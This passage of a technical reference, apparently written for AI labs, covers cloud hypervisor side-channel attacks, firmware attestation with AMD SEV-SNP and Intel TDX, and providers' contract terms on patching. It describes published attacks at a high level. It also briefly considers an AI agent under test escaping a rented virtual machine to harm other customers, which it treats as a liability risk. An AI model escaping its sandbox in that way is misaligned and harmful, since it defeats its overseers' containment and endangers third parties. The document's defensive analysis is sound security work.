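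AWS's practice of giving each guest its own cores doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker shares a core with the hypervisor, not with another customer.

### What the team obtained

The team worked only on dedicated hosts, so no other customer's data was at risk. It told both companies in advance which machines it would attack and when. It used ordinary customer accounts and received no inside information about the hosts' software or defences. AWS and Google confirmed that their dedicated and shared hosts run the same hardware and software, so the results should apply to shared hosts too.

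On each host, the team started one virtual machine as the attacker and others as victims. The victims ran a web server with a private TLS key, which proves a website's identity. Anyone who copies the key can impersonate the site.

| | Google Cloud N1 | AWS C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Intel Skylake | Intel Skylake |
| Bytes read correctly, at about one a second | About 50 per cent | About 95 per cent |
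| Data obtained | The list of other guests, the programs they ran and the private key | The list of other guests and other host data |
| Extra defence | One that Google hasn't described | Guest memory kept out of the hypervisor's reach |

Although Google's extra defence made the readings much less accurate, the attacker could repeat them until they were right. AWS's host leaked data as readily as an ordinary Linux machine, but its hypervisor had no access to the sensitive data.

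Of 28 full attempts on Google Cloud, 25 succeeded, in 14.2 hours on average. The attacker spent most of that time searching the host's memory for a starting point, which could take from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took about 24 minutes. At one byte a second, copying 140 gigabytes of model weights would take about 4,400 years. As with Spectre, keys are therefore at much greater risk than weights.

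The team repeated the test under load on a Google host, because a common objection to such attacks is that they work only on a quiet machine in a laboratory. Three more virtual machines kept the host's caches, disks and network busy, while an outside server sent the victim 100 requests a second. All ten attempts succeeded, in 15.2 hours on average, which is good evidence against the objection, at least for N1 machines.

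Neither company's monitoring detected anything in several months of experiments, although Google had been watching for certain kinds of L1TF attack since 2018. So when a provider says it has seen no exploitation, that is as little reassurance here as it was for Zenbleed.

### Keeping guest memory out of reach

Linux normally maps all of the host's physical memory into its kernel's address space, so KVM can reach every guest's data. AWS removes guest memory from this map. An attacker then can't trick the processor into fetching that data on the hypervisor's behalf, because the hypervisor has no address for it. The defence works whichever processor flaw the attacker uses to read the cache, including flaws not yet discovered.

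The test partly supports AWS's claim that this design gives Nitro "natural immunity" to L1TF. The team couldn't read the victims' memory or find their register contents where KVM usually saves them. *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues, 2025), sent to both companies on 7 May, nevertheless describes one leak between guests. A record the AWS host kept about a victim was missing from the main map, but the hypervisor could still reach it at another address, and the attacker eventually read it.

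The team didn't check whether fragments of guest data remained elsewhere, such as in the buffers for disk and network traffic. It urged Amazon to publish exactly what it unmaps, because security depends on those details. AWS told customers that guest data was "not at risk". The results fit that claim, but outsiders can't yet confirm it for every part of the host's memory.

Host data labeled "non-sensitive" can also be useful to an attacker. Hypervisors place their code and data at random addresses to make memory-corruption flaws harder to exploit. An attacker who can read the host's memory can find those addresses, which would help them exploit a flaw like the one Kim found in KVM.

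Google removed the faulty code and then introduced a related defence, address space isolation, on its vulnerable processors. KVM normally runs with a restricted map that omits sensitive data. It switches to the full map and applies the slower protections only when it needs that data. Google's engineers had developed this idea well before the attack. Weisse, Shahid and colleagues classed the existing protections as either "high overhead" or "incomplete" in their slides on the design, *Address Space Isolation*, and Google had sent a version of the code to Linux developers by 2022. So Google knew that the protections had gaps and had a remedy in development for at least three years before it deployed that remedy on these hosts. Its tenants had no obvious way to learn this from a security bulletin.

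Both defences leave the hypervisor's own data readable. Another proposal runs the hypervisor and the guests on separate cores, which would protect host data too, but its designers haven't reported how it performs with more than one guest.

### A patched host can still be vulnerable

In August 2018, AWS told customers in *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) that all EC2 hosts had the new protections. Google also deployed protections that year, according to a bulletin quoted in Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025). The team's measurements suggest that both statements were true. Even so, in early 2025 Google could have truthfully told a lab that it had patched L1TF while another customer on the same N1 host could have stolen the lab's keys.

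The exposure window defined at the start of this reference therefore closes on the patch date only if the patch stops the attack. A lab that assumed the 2018 patch had closed the window for N1 hosts would have been wrong by about seven years.

The researchers gave the companies a fix for the particular piece of code before publishing the attack on 11 August 2025, 96 days after the report. AWS and Google both installed the fix. But the team warned that removing such code case by case provides "zero security guarantees", because developers keep adding more of it. A lab would learn more by asking whether the hypervisor can reach guest memory at all, and whether the processor has a hardware fix, than by asking whether the provider has patched a particular flaw.

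Machines of the same type can differ in whether their processors are vulnerable. AWS's C5 machines have either Skylake processors, which are vulnerable, or newer Cascade Lake processors, which aren't, and the team easily got a Skylake host. There is no public data on how many such hosts remain. Among the Intel-based types on offer, the team found that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose types and 4 of Google's 20 might still use vulnerable processors.

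A recent GPU server is unlikely to have such an old processor, and the team tested no GPU hosts, so it is hard to conclude much about training machines from these results. They matter more for the small machines that hold a lab's keys, if those still share hosts with other customers' machines. Choosing a newer machine type avoids L1TF.

### VMScape and newer processors

A month after the Amsterdam team's disclosure, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that current processors can have similar gaps. Their attack, VMScape, is a form of Spectre variant 2, which manipulates the processor's predictions. According to their summary, quoted in Openwall (2025), every AMD Zen processor, including the latest, Zen 5, fails to keep guest and host predictions apart. Intel's Coffee Lake processors are also affected.

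VMScape read the memory of QEMU, the device emulator. On a host with a Zen 4 processor, it leaked 32 bytes a second and exposed disk encryption keys, according to the abstract quoted by Semiconductor Engineering (2025). OODA Loop's *VMScape* reports that extracting a key takes about 18 minutes. Reading a 32-byte key at 32 bytes a second takes one second, so the attacker must spend most of the 18 minutes finding it.

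Linux distributions released patches that clear the processor's predictions when a guest returns control to the host. The researchers found that the patches slow the system only slightly in common cases, so a provider has no strong reason to delay. A small GPU cloud that runs QEMU on AMD processors would have needed the patch, and a tenant there should ask when the provider patched its hosts.

Google doesn't run QEMU, and AWS's Nitro cards do much of the work that QEMU would otherwise do, so the published VMScape attack probably wouldn't work on either cloud without changes. Both could still be vulnerable, because the weakness is in the processor and could affect other device programs that run on the host. AWS's list for Zenbleed included its G5 GPU machines, so they presumably have Zen 2 processors, which VMScape affects. A tenant of a large cloud should look for a notice that mentions CVE-2025-40300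 and covers its own machine type.

### Testing a host from inside a guest

The Amsterdam team measured the processor directly because they didn't trust the hypervisor's description of it. Skylake and older Intel processors record the last 93 branches, the points where a program took one of two paths, while the newer Ice Lake records 194. A program can estimate this number by testing how well the processor predicts its branches. The result only narrows down the processor model, since Cascade Lake also records 93.

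Timing also reveals some of the hypervisor's protections. If the hypervisor has cleared the cache, the guest's next memory accesses take longer. If two of the guest's virtual processors slow each other down in a particular way, they are probably sharing a core. The team worked out from such clues that both clouds cleared the cache only in some circumstances and didn't idle the second thread. It also found that Google's interface had misreported the rented host's memory. The interface listed 624 gigabytes, but the attack had to follow addresses at around 800 gigabytes.

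A lab with good engineers could adapt these measurements to find out which broad class of processor its machines use and whether certain protections are on. That is more than it could learn from most bulletins. But the measurements can detect a protection only if it changes the machine's timing. The team had to run the first stage of the attack to confirm that each hypervisor contained the faulty code. A fix for a flaw like Januscape would probably leave no timing difference, and testing for the flaw with an exploit could crash the host.

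The legal position also depends on how far a test goes. Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* require researchers to target only their own accounts, never try to access anyone else's data, and avoid disrupting the service or breaking the law. Timing a program inside the lab's own virtual machine seems to fit these rules. Running the attack on a shared host clearly doesn't, because it could read another customer's memory. Running it on a dedicated host is doubtful, because the hypervisor's memory belongs to Google and may contain Google's own credentials. A lab should get written permission first, as the team did. It would also need to check any other provider's rules and the relevant computer-crime law.

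For this attack, an easier option is for a lab to ask its provider to run the team's published code on the machine types it rents and share the outcome. Both AWS and Google have already used that code to reproduce the team's results.

Any test covers only the hosts that somebody tries. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a provider's hosts is unpatched, and a lab runs a perfect test on $n$ hosts chosen at random. The chance that it finds no unpatched host is

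$$(1-p)^n.$$

A test of 30 hosts will miss every unpatched host about 4 per cent of the time if 10 per cent of the hosts are unpatched, and about 74 per cent of the time if 1 per cent are. Sampling can expose a provider that is far behind, but it won't reliably find the last few unpatched hosts in a rollout. The lab would have to test every host running a virtual machine that holds its keys, and test again whenever the provider moved that virtual machine.

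Most published attacks also target providers that welcome such research. AWS sponsored part of the Amsterdam team's work, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data*, and Google paid the team a reward of more than $150,000. The researchers said they didn't conclude that either company's security was lacking, and suspected that clouds with closed security policies put their users at more risk. They notified other providers but didn't attack them. A lab that left Google because of the N1 result could easily end up less safe if it moved to a cloud that had never allowed such a test.

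## Checking host firmware by attestation

A guest can look up its processor's microcode version, but the hypervisor supplies the answer. With attestation, the processor signs the answer using a key that the hypervisor doesn't have. This works only in confidential virtual machines, and it covers the microcode and a few pieces of security firmware, not the hypervisor.

### Why Linux distrusts the number

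Some of the early microcode for Spectre was faulty, so the Linux kernel checked for the bad versions. Wilk (2018), in *Don't check microcode versions when running under hypervisors*, switched this check off inside virtual machines. He wrote that hypervisors misstate the version, that the correct version becomes unclear once a guest moves to another host, and that guests should "just sing lalalala and trust" the cloud vendors. Petkov (2018), in *Allow userspace to define the microcode version*, reviewed a related proposal to let host software choose the version number. He asked whether guests would then have two revisions, "both of which are most likely wrong".

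Hyper-V guests can't use the microcode revision number to check whether the host is patched, because they always see 0xFFFFFFFF, the largest value the field can hold (Kelley, 2024, *Don't disable INVLPG if "incomplete Global INVLPG flushes" is fixed by microcode*). Any test for "this version or newer" therefore passes, however old the microcode is.

A guest could instead test for features that new microcode adds. Linux stopped doing this for the Inception vulnerability in 2023 because a feature the guest detects might disappear after a live migration (Poimboeuf 2023, *Don't probe microcode in a guest*).

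### One AMD report, from request to signature

AMD's system for confidential virtual machines is called SEV-SNP. It encrypts each guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, manages these keys and signs the attestation reports. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

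1. The lab's own server sends the guest a random number.
2. The guest asks the secure processor for a report and supplies 64 bytes to include in it, such as a hash of the random number and a new public key.
3. The request passes through the hypervisor in encrypted form. The hypervisor can block it but can't read or alter it.
4. The secure processor signs a report of about a kilobyte.
5. The lab's server downloads AMD's certificates and checks the chain. AMD's root key certifies a key for the processor family, which certifies the key on this particular chip.
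6. The server compares the report's contents with what it expects.

The random number proves that the report is new, and the public key lets the lab encrypt a message that only this guest can read.

The report includes the version numbers of the firmware that the guest has to trust, known as its trusted computing base (TCB). On AMD's third- and fourth-generation server processors, Milan and Genoa, a TCB version has four parts: the secure processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode. The report gives four TCB versions:

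| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Current | What is running now |
| Committed | The oldest version to which the machine can return |
| Reported | The version behind the signing key, which the host can set lower |
| Launch | What was running when the guest started |

### Which version to check

AMD's own advice differs from that of Asad and colleagues. In slides for a Linux conference, Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, suggests using the committed version to decide whether the firmware fixes the flaws a tenant cares about. Asad and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for the reported version. Powell also gives the rule that connects them:

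$$\text{reported} \le \text{committed} \le \text{current}.$$

If the reported version is high enough, the current and committed versions must be too, so checking the reported version is the stricter test. The reported version is also harder to fake. The chip derives its signing key from a built-in secret and that version, in a way that prevents old firmware from working out the key for a newer version. An attacker who had taken over old firmware could write any current or committed version into a report, but would have to sign it with the old key, and the certificate would show this.

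The drawback is that the reported version can lag behind the running firmware. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists a host command that makes the new firmware permanent and raises the reported version to match. Another command sets the reported version separately. A provider may delay raising the reported version because AMD needs time to issue certificates for the new key.

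### Refusing to release a key

In February 2025, Google Cloud published minimum versions for CVE-2024-56161, a flaw that let an attacker with root access to a physical machine compromise the confidential virtual machines on it. The minimum versions were 4 for the boot loader, 24 for the SEV-SNP firmware and 219 for the microcode.

A lab could enforce these minimums with a key server. The lab would store its model weights encrypted, and the server would release the decryption key only to a guest whose report met all three. The server must compare each part separately, because newer microcode doesn't make up for older firmware.

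Suppose four hosts have the right boot loader and microcode but differ in their SEV-SNP firmware:

| Host | Current | Committed | Reported | Release the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24 | 24 | Yes |
| B | 24 | 24 | 23 | No |
| C | 24 | 23 | 23 | No |
| D | 23 | 23 | 23 | No |

Host D is unpatched. Host C has the fix, but the provider could still roll it back to version 23. The alarm for host B is false and will clear once the provider raises the reported version. For host A, the server encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report and sends the result to the guest.

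The server can't take the key back afterwards. If AMD announces another flaw a month later, the guest on host A still has the key, however long the provider takes to patch. So the lab should request new reports regularly and be ready to stop guests whose hosts fall behind on patches.

Regular reports can also show when the provider patched a host, which security bulletins don't. If the current version is 23 in Monday's report and 24 in Tuesday's, the provider installed the new firmware between the two, which narrows $t_{\text{patch}}$ to within a day. A report signed with the chip's own key also identifies the chip, so the lab can tell whether the provider updated the host or moved the guest.

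### Intel TDX

TDX is Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) describes how a guest requests a report from the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential guests. The report includes the platform's security version and 64 bytes that the requester supplies. A protected program on the host checks the report and signs it to produce a "quote", whose certificates lead back to Intel.

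Intel publishes lists of security versions for its processors, and the lab's verifier uses them to label the platform. "Up to date" means the platform has the latest fixes on the list, and "out of date" means it lacks at least one. Other labels mean a setting or the guest's software needs to change. A lab could release its key only to platforms that are up to date.

This is easier than using AMD's version numbers because Intel maintains the list of thresholds. But a platform can pass against an old copy of the list and fail against a new one, so the lab should record which copy it used.

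### The hypervisor isn't in the report

Attestation can't show whether a provider has fixed Januscape or Zapscape, because the reports deliberately leave out the host's hypervisor. SEV-SNP and TDX are meant to protect a guest even from a malicious hypervisor, so in principle the hypervisor's version doesn't matter. Powell's slides also list the BIOS, device drivers and cloud management software as untrusted. Google Cloud fixed Zapscape by live patching KVM, which alone would not have changed any version number in an AMD report.

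A confidential virtual machine does reduce what an attacker gains from such an escape. If another customer used Zapscape to take over the host, a confidential guest's memory would still be encrypted, and the hardware would detect tampering. The attacker could stop the guest, study its timing, and read any unencrypted data the guest shares with the hypervisor for disk or network traffic. To read model weights in the guest's protected memory, the attacker would normally need a second flaw, in the processor or its security firmware. Attestation lets the lab check whether many such flaws have been fixed.

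Attestation helps less when a lab is testing an AI agent. SEV-SNP protects the guest from the host, not the reverse, so an agent that escapes from a confidential virtual machine still controls the host. Attestation also doesn't protect against an intruder already inside the lab's guest, who sees its memory unencrypted.

### What each cloud's attestation covers

Eisoldt and colleagues compared the three largest clouds in March 2025. The table draws mainly on their findings:

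| Service | Who signs | What the signature covers | What the tenant must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud with SEV-SNP | AMD's chip | AMD versions and the guest's initial state | AMD's chip and firmware, and the parts of the software stack that Google controls |
| AWS with SEV-SNP | AMD's chip | AMD versions and the guest's virtual firmware | The guest's operating system image, which an AWS tool modifies |
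| Azure with SEV-SNP | AMD's chip | AMD versions when the guest started | Microsoft's software layer inside the guest |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | The enclave's code | AWS's hypervisor and hardware |
| Google Cloud with plain SEV | Google's virtual security chip | How the guest started | Google |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | The GPU | The GPU's firmware and settings | The rest of the server, unless the processor has its own attestation |

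Eisoldt and colleagues concluded that all three companies kept control of critical software, which contradicted the companies' claims about confidential computing. This criticism is fair if a lab wants protection from the provider. But a lab that mainly worries about slow patching can still learn a lot from AMD's signed version numbers.

Azure's attestation reports were the least useful for checking host firmware. Microsoft's software layer requested a report when the guest started and stored it, so after three months the report would still have shown the firmware versions from the guest's first day. Azure's confidential containers could request new reports directly from the chip.

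The layer was also closed source, so tenants couldn't rebuild it and check its measurement. This may have changed, since *Proof of Cloud* (2025) refers to the closed version as the one Microsoft used before OpenHCL, its open-source replacement. A lab on Azure should ask which version its machines use and whether it can now get a new report at any time.

AWS signs its reports with a type of key that doesn't identify the chip, so if the firmware version changes between two reports, the lab can't tell from the reports whether AWS patched the host or moved the guest to another one.

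Few AI machines offer any of this. According to Google Cloud's *Release notes*, the a3-highgpu-1g combines TDX with one H100 GPU, and the g4-standard-48 combines plain SEV with one RTX PRO 6000. The g4 became generally available in August 2026, a year after the a3, but provides weaker evidence. Plain SEV encrypts memory but doesn't protect its integrity or give a running guest a report signed by the chip.

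Azure has a similar machine with one H100 and an AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. AWS introduced SEV-SNP on general-purpose machines without GPUs. If a machine's processor and GPU can both produce attestation reports, a lab should require both reports before it releases a key, because the weights usually pass through the processor's memory on their way to the GPU.

As of 2 September 2026, Google's release notes listed no confidential machine with eight GPUs. On Google Cloud, attestation is therefore more useful for serving a small model or protecting a key service than for a large training run.

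### When the reports can't be trusted

On 14 April 2026, Google announced fixes for two flaws in AMD's firmware. One could have let a malicious hypervisor cause writes to a confidential guest's memory. Its CVE number dates from 2023, so AMD may have known about it for more than two years.

The other, Fabricked, was more serious. It could let a malicious host read and change all of a guest's memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The researchers' paper, *Fabricked* (2026), adds that the host could forge attestation reports and that none of SEV-SNP's mechanisms would detect it.

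Google rated both flaws "Medium", perhaps because the attacker must already control the host. But customers rent confidential machines to protect themselves from such an attacker. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found a related flaw that lets the hypervisor trick AMD's secure processor into writing values the attacker chooses.

AMD's versioned keys should limit the damage from a forged report. An attacker on a host with old firmware can sign only with the old version's key, so a lab that requires the patched version will reject the report.

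Shen and Qin (2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) broke this safeguard on Milan processors using software alone. They extracted the secret that the chip uses to derive its signing keys and could then forge reports for any firmware version. They told AMD about the first part of the attack on 6 January 2026 and the second on 8 April. AMD asked them to keep the first part secret until 12 May.

This undermines the key server in the earlier example, because Google introduced SEV-SNP on N2D machines with Milan processors. An attacker who had extracted a chip's secret could send the lab a forged report with version 24. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD patched the flaw that the attack starts with. But the secret is permanent, so a later update can't protect a chip whose secret an attacker has already copied.

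The attack requires control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. AWS and Google Cloud use security chips that block unauthorised firmware changes, which should make replacing the firmware difficult for an outsider, though a dishonest provider would find it easier.

Intel's firmware has had similar problems. In August 2026 Google published a bulletin on TDX flaws that could let an attacker with control of the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt guest memory. The bulletin says Google had already applied the fixes, but the release note from the same day says Google "is" addressing the flaw. Google's February notices on an earlier set of TDX flaws conflicted in the same way. A lab could check whether its own machines had the fixes by requesting new quotes, once Intel's list included them.

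Neither AMD nor Intel promises to prevent physical attacks. Asad and colleagues mention three recent ones, TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM. TEE.fail and Battering RAM use a device placed between the processor and its memory. BadRAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same place. All three require somebody to handle the server, so they matter most to a lab that fears a rogue data-centre employee or a government with access to the building. AMD's firmware now checks for the BadRAM problem when the machine starts, and a lab should require an attestation report showing that the check finished.

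### Waiting until a fix can be checked

A provider can patch a host before tenants can confirm the patch by attestation. For the flaw that Google announced in February 2025, providers could load new microcode through the operating system, but SEV-SNP attestation also needed a BIOS update, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. SecurityWeek quoted AMD as saying that updating the BIOS and rebooting would "enable attestation of the mitigation". If a GPU host can't live-migrate its guests, the provider might therefore have to stop a job just so the tenant can verify the fix.

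Secrecy can cause a longer delay, as the dates for Fabricked show:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Researchers tell AMD |
| 26 November 2025 | AMD releases firmware for its EPYC 9005 processors |
| 15 December 2025 | AMD releases firmware for Genoa processors |
| 14 April 2026 | Google announces the flaw and says it has applied the fix |

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gave the minimum versions that Google's bulletin left out, and they depend on the processor. The SEV-SNP firmware must be at version 28 or later on Genoa, but only version 5 or later on the EPYC 9005. A lab that set the same minimum for both could refuse patched EPYC 9005 hosts if it chose version 28, or accept unpatched Genoa hosts if it chose version 5.

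The fixed firmware had been out for 139 days on the EPYC 9005 and 120 days on Genoa before Google announced the flaw. Until then, labs had no public reason to require the new firmware, but they could have required it without knowing about the flaw. A lab that tracks the firmware versions on its own machines can raise the minimum version it accepts whenever most of the machines move to a newer one. This would sometimes let it benefit from a secret fix months before the announcement.

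A lab that raises the minimum firmware version it accepts loses capacity until the provider finishes the rollout. If 90 per cent of hosts have the new firmware, a lab that needs 100 guests on separate, randomly chosen hosts would have to start about 111 on average to get 100 that pass. If it started only 100, the chance that all would pass is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 per cent. A lab could reasonably raise the minimum first for the few machines that hold its most important keys.

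A strict key server can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. In October 2025 a firmware update changed the format of AMD reports on Google Cloud, and Google warned that software written for the old format might stop working. Earlier that year, confidential machines running Ubuntu 25.04 or SLES 15 SP7 lost remote attestation, and Google advised customers to return to an older release. A lab whose key server depended on those reports could not have started new guests, even on fully patched hosts, until it fixed the problem.

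## What cloud contracts say about patching

The standard terms of AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle set no deadline for patching hosts. All four companies promise general security measures and regular audits, and AWS, Microsoft and Google also promise to report some breaches. A lab that can't inspect its provider's hosts can use these promises to learn a little about patching, but they give it almost no way to make the provider patch by a particular date.

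### The nearest thing to a duty to patch

AWS (2026) promises in its standard customer agreement to implement "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure Your Content". A lab could argue that leaving a known escape flaw open for months is unreasonable. But AWS promises only to help the customer secure its content, and the same agreement provides the services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that content will be secure. The clause predates the disclosure of Spectre and every later flaw described here, since the same wording appears in an AWS agreement that a company filed with the US securities regulator in 2017.

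AWS goes further for customers of its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud run by staff in the EU. For them, AWS (2025) commits to regular vulnerability assessments and to tracking the problems it identifies to resolution "in a timely manner", a phrase it doesn't define. The commitment covers AWS's servers and host software, which should include the hypervisor. Read literally, though, it applies to problems that AWS's own assessments find, and AWS often learns of hypervisor or processor flaws from others under embargo.

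Microsoft (2025) lists its security measures for core online services in its April 2025 data protection addendum, and patching isn't among them. The addendum mentions keeping products "up to date" only as one of the purposes for which Microsoft may process customers' data. Microsoft's promise to comply with ISO 27001 and ISO 27002, two international security standards, is more useful, because ISO 27002 includes guidance on managing technical vulnerabilities.

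An Azure customer keeps the edition of Microsoft's data protection addendum that was current when it subscribed or last renewed, so two labs may have different terms. AWS, by contrast, can change its standard agreement at any time by posting a new version. The latest edition of the addendum that Microsoft lists dates from November 2026. Microsoft also changed the addendum that May to shorten the notice it gives before using certain new subcontractors, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days*.

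Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* has a long security appendix that covers topics from code review to fire door alarms. The appendix says that Google's servers run a customised version of Linux but doesn't say how quickly Google fixes flaws in it.

Oracle comes closest to describing a schedule. It "aims" to finish fixing its cloud services, including any reboots, within planned maintenance windows, and it carries out emergency maintenance for severe flaws. This wording sets no deadline, and Oracle decides which flaws are severe, partly by using the standard severity scores that were a poor guide to Januscape.

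All four companies give precise numbers or dates for other things:

| Company | Nearest thing to a promise to patch hosts | A number or date it does give |
|---|---|---|
| AWS (European Sovereign Cloud) | Tracks problems to resolution "in a timely manner" | Reviews staff access rights at least every quarter |
| Microsoft | Complies with ISO 27001 and 27002 | Requires passwords of at least eight characters |
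| Google | Maintains its listed security measures | Deletes data within 180 days of a customer's instruction |
| Oracle | "Aims" to use planned maintenance windows | Publishes release dates for software patches |

Oracle began monthly releases of critical fixes in May 2026 and announced the dates in advance, but those dates are for customers who run its software themselves. Customers of the cloud services it manages receive updates "automatically", with no date given. Oracle's *Critical Patch Updates, Security Alerts and Bulletins* tells cloud customers who want more information to file a service request. A lab on Oracle's cloud should do so after any serious flaw, since this is at least an official channel for asking.

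A contract can set a patching deadline that starts when a tested fix becomes available and allows for a staged rollout. Providers can reasonably object to a fixed deadline without those conditions. For several months in 2017, Google knew about variant 2 of Spectre but had no acceptable fix, and a contract requiring one within 30 days would have forced it to slow its customers' machines or break its promise. A short deadline could also push a provider to install a bad update everywhere at once.

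### If the patch comes late

Under AWS's standard terms, a lab can end the agreement over a material breach only if AWS fails to fix the breach within 30 days of receiving notice. AWS could dispute that a delay in patching the lab's hosts is a material breach, and even if it is one, AWS could keep the contract by patching them within that period. Google's longest known delay between a public KVM fix and a bulletin in 2026 was 17 days, so the hosts would usually be patched before a lab could use this right. The lab can also close its account at any time without giving a reason, so the right to leave over a breach is valuable mainly to a customer that has committed to years of spending.

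Service credits don't help either, because a vulnerable host is still running. In an earlier version of its Service Terms, AWS let customers request a credit for charges they had paid while a service was unavailable. Under those terms, a lab paying $24 an hour for each of 1,000 hosts could request $48,000 for a two-hour outage, but nothing for two weeks in which the hosts ran unpatched. If credits influence a provider at all, they encourage it to put off a disruptive reboot.

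If somebody steals the weights, the contract's limits on liability are a bigger obstacle to the lab's claim for damages. AWS limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the services that gave rise to the claim. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, describes a similar 12-month cap at Google Cloud. The cap might be large for a lab that spends billions of dollars a year, but AWS separately excludes liability for lost profits and for the value of the customer's content. A model's weights are presumably content, so the lab couldn't recover their value, however high the cap.

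The lab would also have to show that the late patch caused the theft, which is hard when the provider holds whatever records exist from the host.

Labs that buy through an intermediary can be in an even weaker position. Their contract is with the intermediary, which does not control the hosts. In one clause in *AWS Security Sample Clauses*, from Law Insider's contract database, a company disclaims liability for any failure by AWS to take appropriate security measures, unless the company wilfully caused the failure.

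### When the attacker is the lab's own agent

Under AWS's standard terms, a lab could owe AWS an unlimited amount if one of its AI agents escaped from a rented virtual machine and damaged another customer's systems, even if the agent escaped through a flaw that only AWS could have patched. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. They must also cover AWS's losses from third-party claims about their use of the service, and the 12-month liability cap doesn't apply to these payments.

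The lab's one good defence would be that customers aren't responsible for activity under their accounts to the extent that AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. The lab would argue that AWS had breached it by failing to take "reasonable and appropriate measures", and a court might have to decide how many days a reasonable provider takes to patch a hypervisor. I doubt anybody wrote the clause with this case in mind, and a lab that tests dangerous agents should try to negotiate a clearer one.

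AWS can also suspend a customer immediately on notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to others. An attempted escape would almost certainly qualify, and AWS could suspend all of the lab's services, including those unrelated to the test.

### What a provider must report

AWS, Microsoft and Google all promise to tell customers "without undue delay" about breaches that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of data, or to unauthorised access to it. Microsoft sets a limit of 72 hours for its core services. If a provider discovers a serious flaw on its hosts and takes a month to fix it, these clauses don't require it to tell anybody unless it is aware of such a breach.

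The contracts also differ over what data counts:

- Microsoft includes all data and software that the customer supplies through the online service, so the theft of model weights from an Azure host should trigger a notice.
- Google treats personal data as only one part of the customer data its duty covers, so weights probably count there too.
- AWS's duty in the European Sovereign Cloud addendum covers only personal data, which weights normally aren't.

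AWS's terms may therefore protect a lab's chatbot servers better than its training cluster, because the chatbot servers hold users' conversations. If AWS found out that an intruder had taken over a chatbot host and read those conversations, it would have to notify the lab, which could then work out that the weights in the same memory were at risk. The addendum wouldn't require a notice if the intruder took over a training host that held no personal data.

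The contracts are less clear about what a provider must do when it knows that someone controlled a host but can't tell which guests' memory they read, because the definitions require a breach that led to access. A cautious provider would warn every customer who had a guest on the host. A lab would benefit from getting a written commitment to do so, because it needs to replace its keys after any such intrusion, even if the provider can't prove that anyone copied them.

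When Google reports a breach, its notice has to describe the customer's affected resources, the steps Google has taken or plans to take, and anything it recommends the customer do. Tenants get considerably less detail from a security bulletin.

### What the auditors check

Large providers mostly answer questions about their security with audit reports. Google promises to keep an ISO 27001 certificate and to update its SOC 2 report every year. AWS offers similar documents to sovereign-cloud customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and Microsoft has an outside firm start each of its audits at least once a year.

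An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working system for managing security risks. The auditor checks that the company has a process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and that staff follow it. The certificate doesn't list individual flaws.

A SOC 2 report is more detailed. The company describes its controls, and an outside accountancy firm assesses them against a set of criteria. In a type 1 report, the auditor looks at the design of the controls on a single date. In a type 2 report, which is the one to ask for, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually six months to a year. For patching, the auditor generally picks some fixes or hosts and checks the records against the company's own policy.

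A clean report means that the provider followed that policy. If a provider allows itself 30 days to install critical fixes, a host that it patches on day 29 passes the audit, even if attackers had a working exploit by day 7 and the host was exposed for 22 days.

Sampling is another limitation. If a provider installed 500 fixes during the year and the auditor examined 25 of them at random, the chance that the sample included a particular hypervisor fix is

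$$\frac{25}{500} = 5\%.$$

These numbers are invented, but an auditor of a very large fleet can't check every fix. Even when the auditor checks a fix, a sample of hosts could miss the few that the provider patched late, just as a lab's own tests could.

A clean report is still decent evidence that the provider tracks vulnerabilities and usually follows its own rules, which a small GPU cloud may not do. The lab should read the full report, find the patching deadline in the provider's description of its controls, and look for any exceptions the auditor recorded. The report probably won't show when the provider fixed Januscape.

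### Audits at the customer's request

Some customers can demand their own audit, but the standard right to one comes from privacy law. Google allows these audits when that law requires them and may charge for its costs. Microsoft allows them when its existing reports can't reasonably satisfy the customer's obligations under data protection law. The customer must use an independent, accredited firm and also pay for Microsoft's time. Microsoft must give the auditor access to the relevant systems and facilities and promptly correct any material failure.

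In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, customers exercise their audit rights by instructing AWS to carry out its usual audit. They can ask for something different, and if AWS refuses they can end the agreement.

A lab that serves a chatbot handles a lot of personal data, so it might be able to use these rights to examine how the provider patches the hosts that process that data, though this would be slow and expensive. Banks and some other regulated customers have stronger rights, which the next section covers.

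Microsoft promises to give customers its security policy and other information they "reasonably" request about its security practices. A lab on Azure can fairly ask what deadline Microsoft sets for patching critical flaws in Hyper-V, and whether the deadline differs for GPU hosts. But Microsoft might argue that the dates when it patched particular hosts aren't information about its practices.

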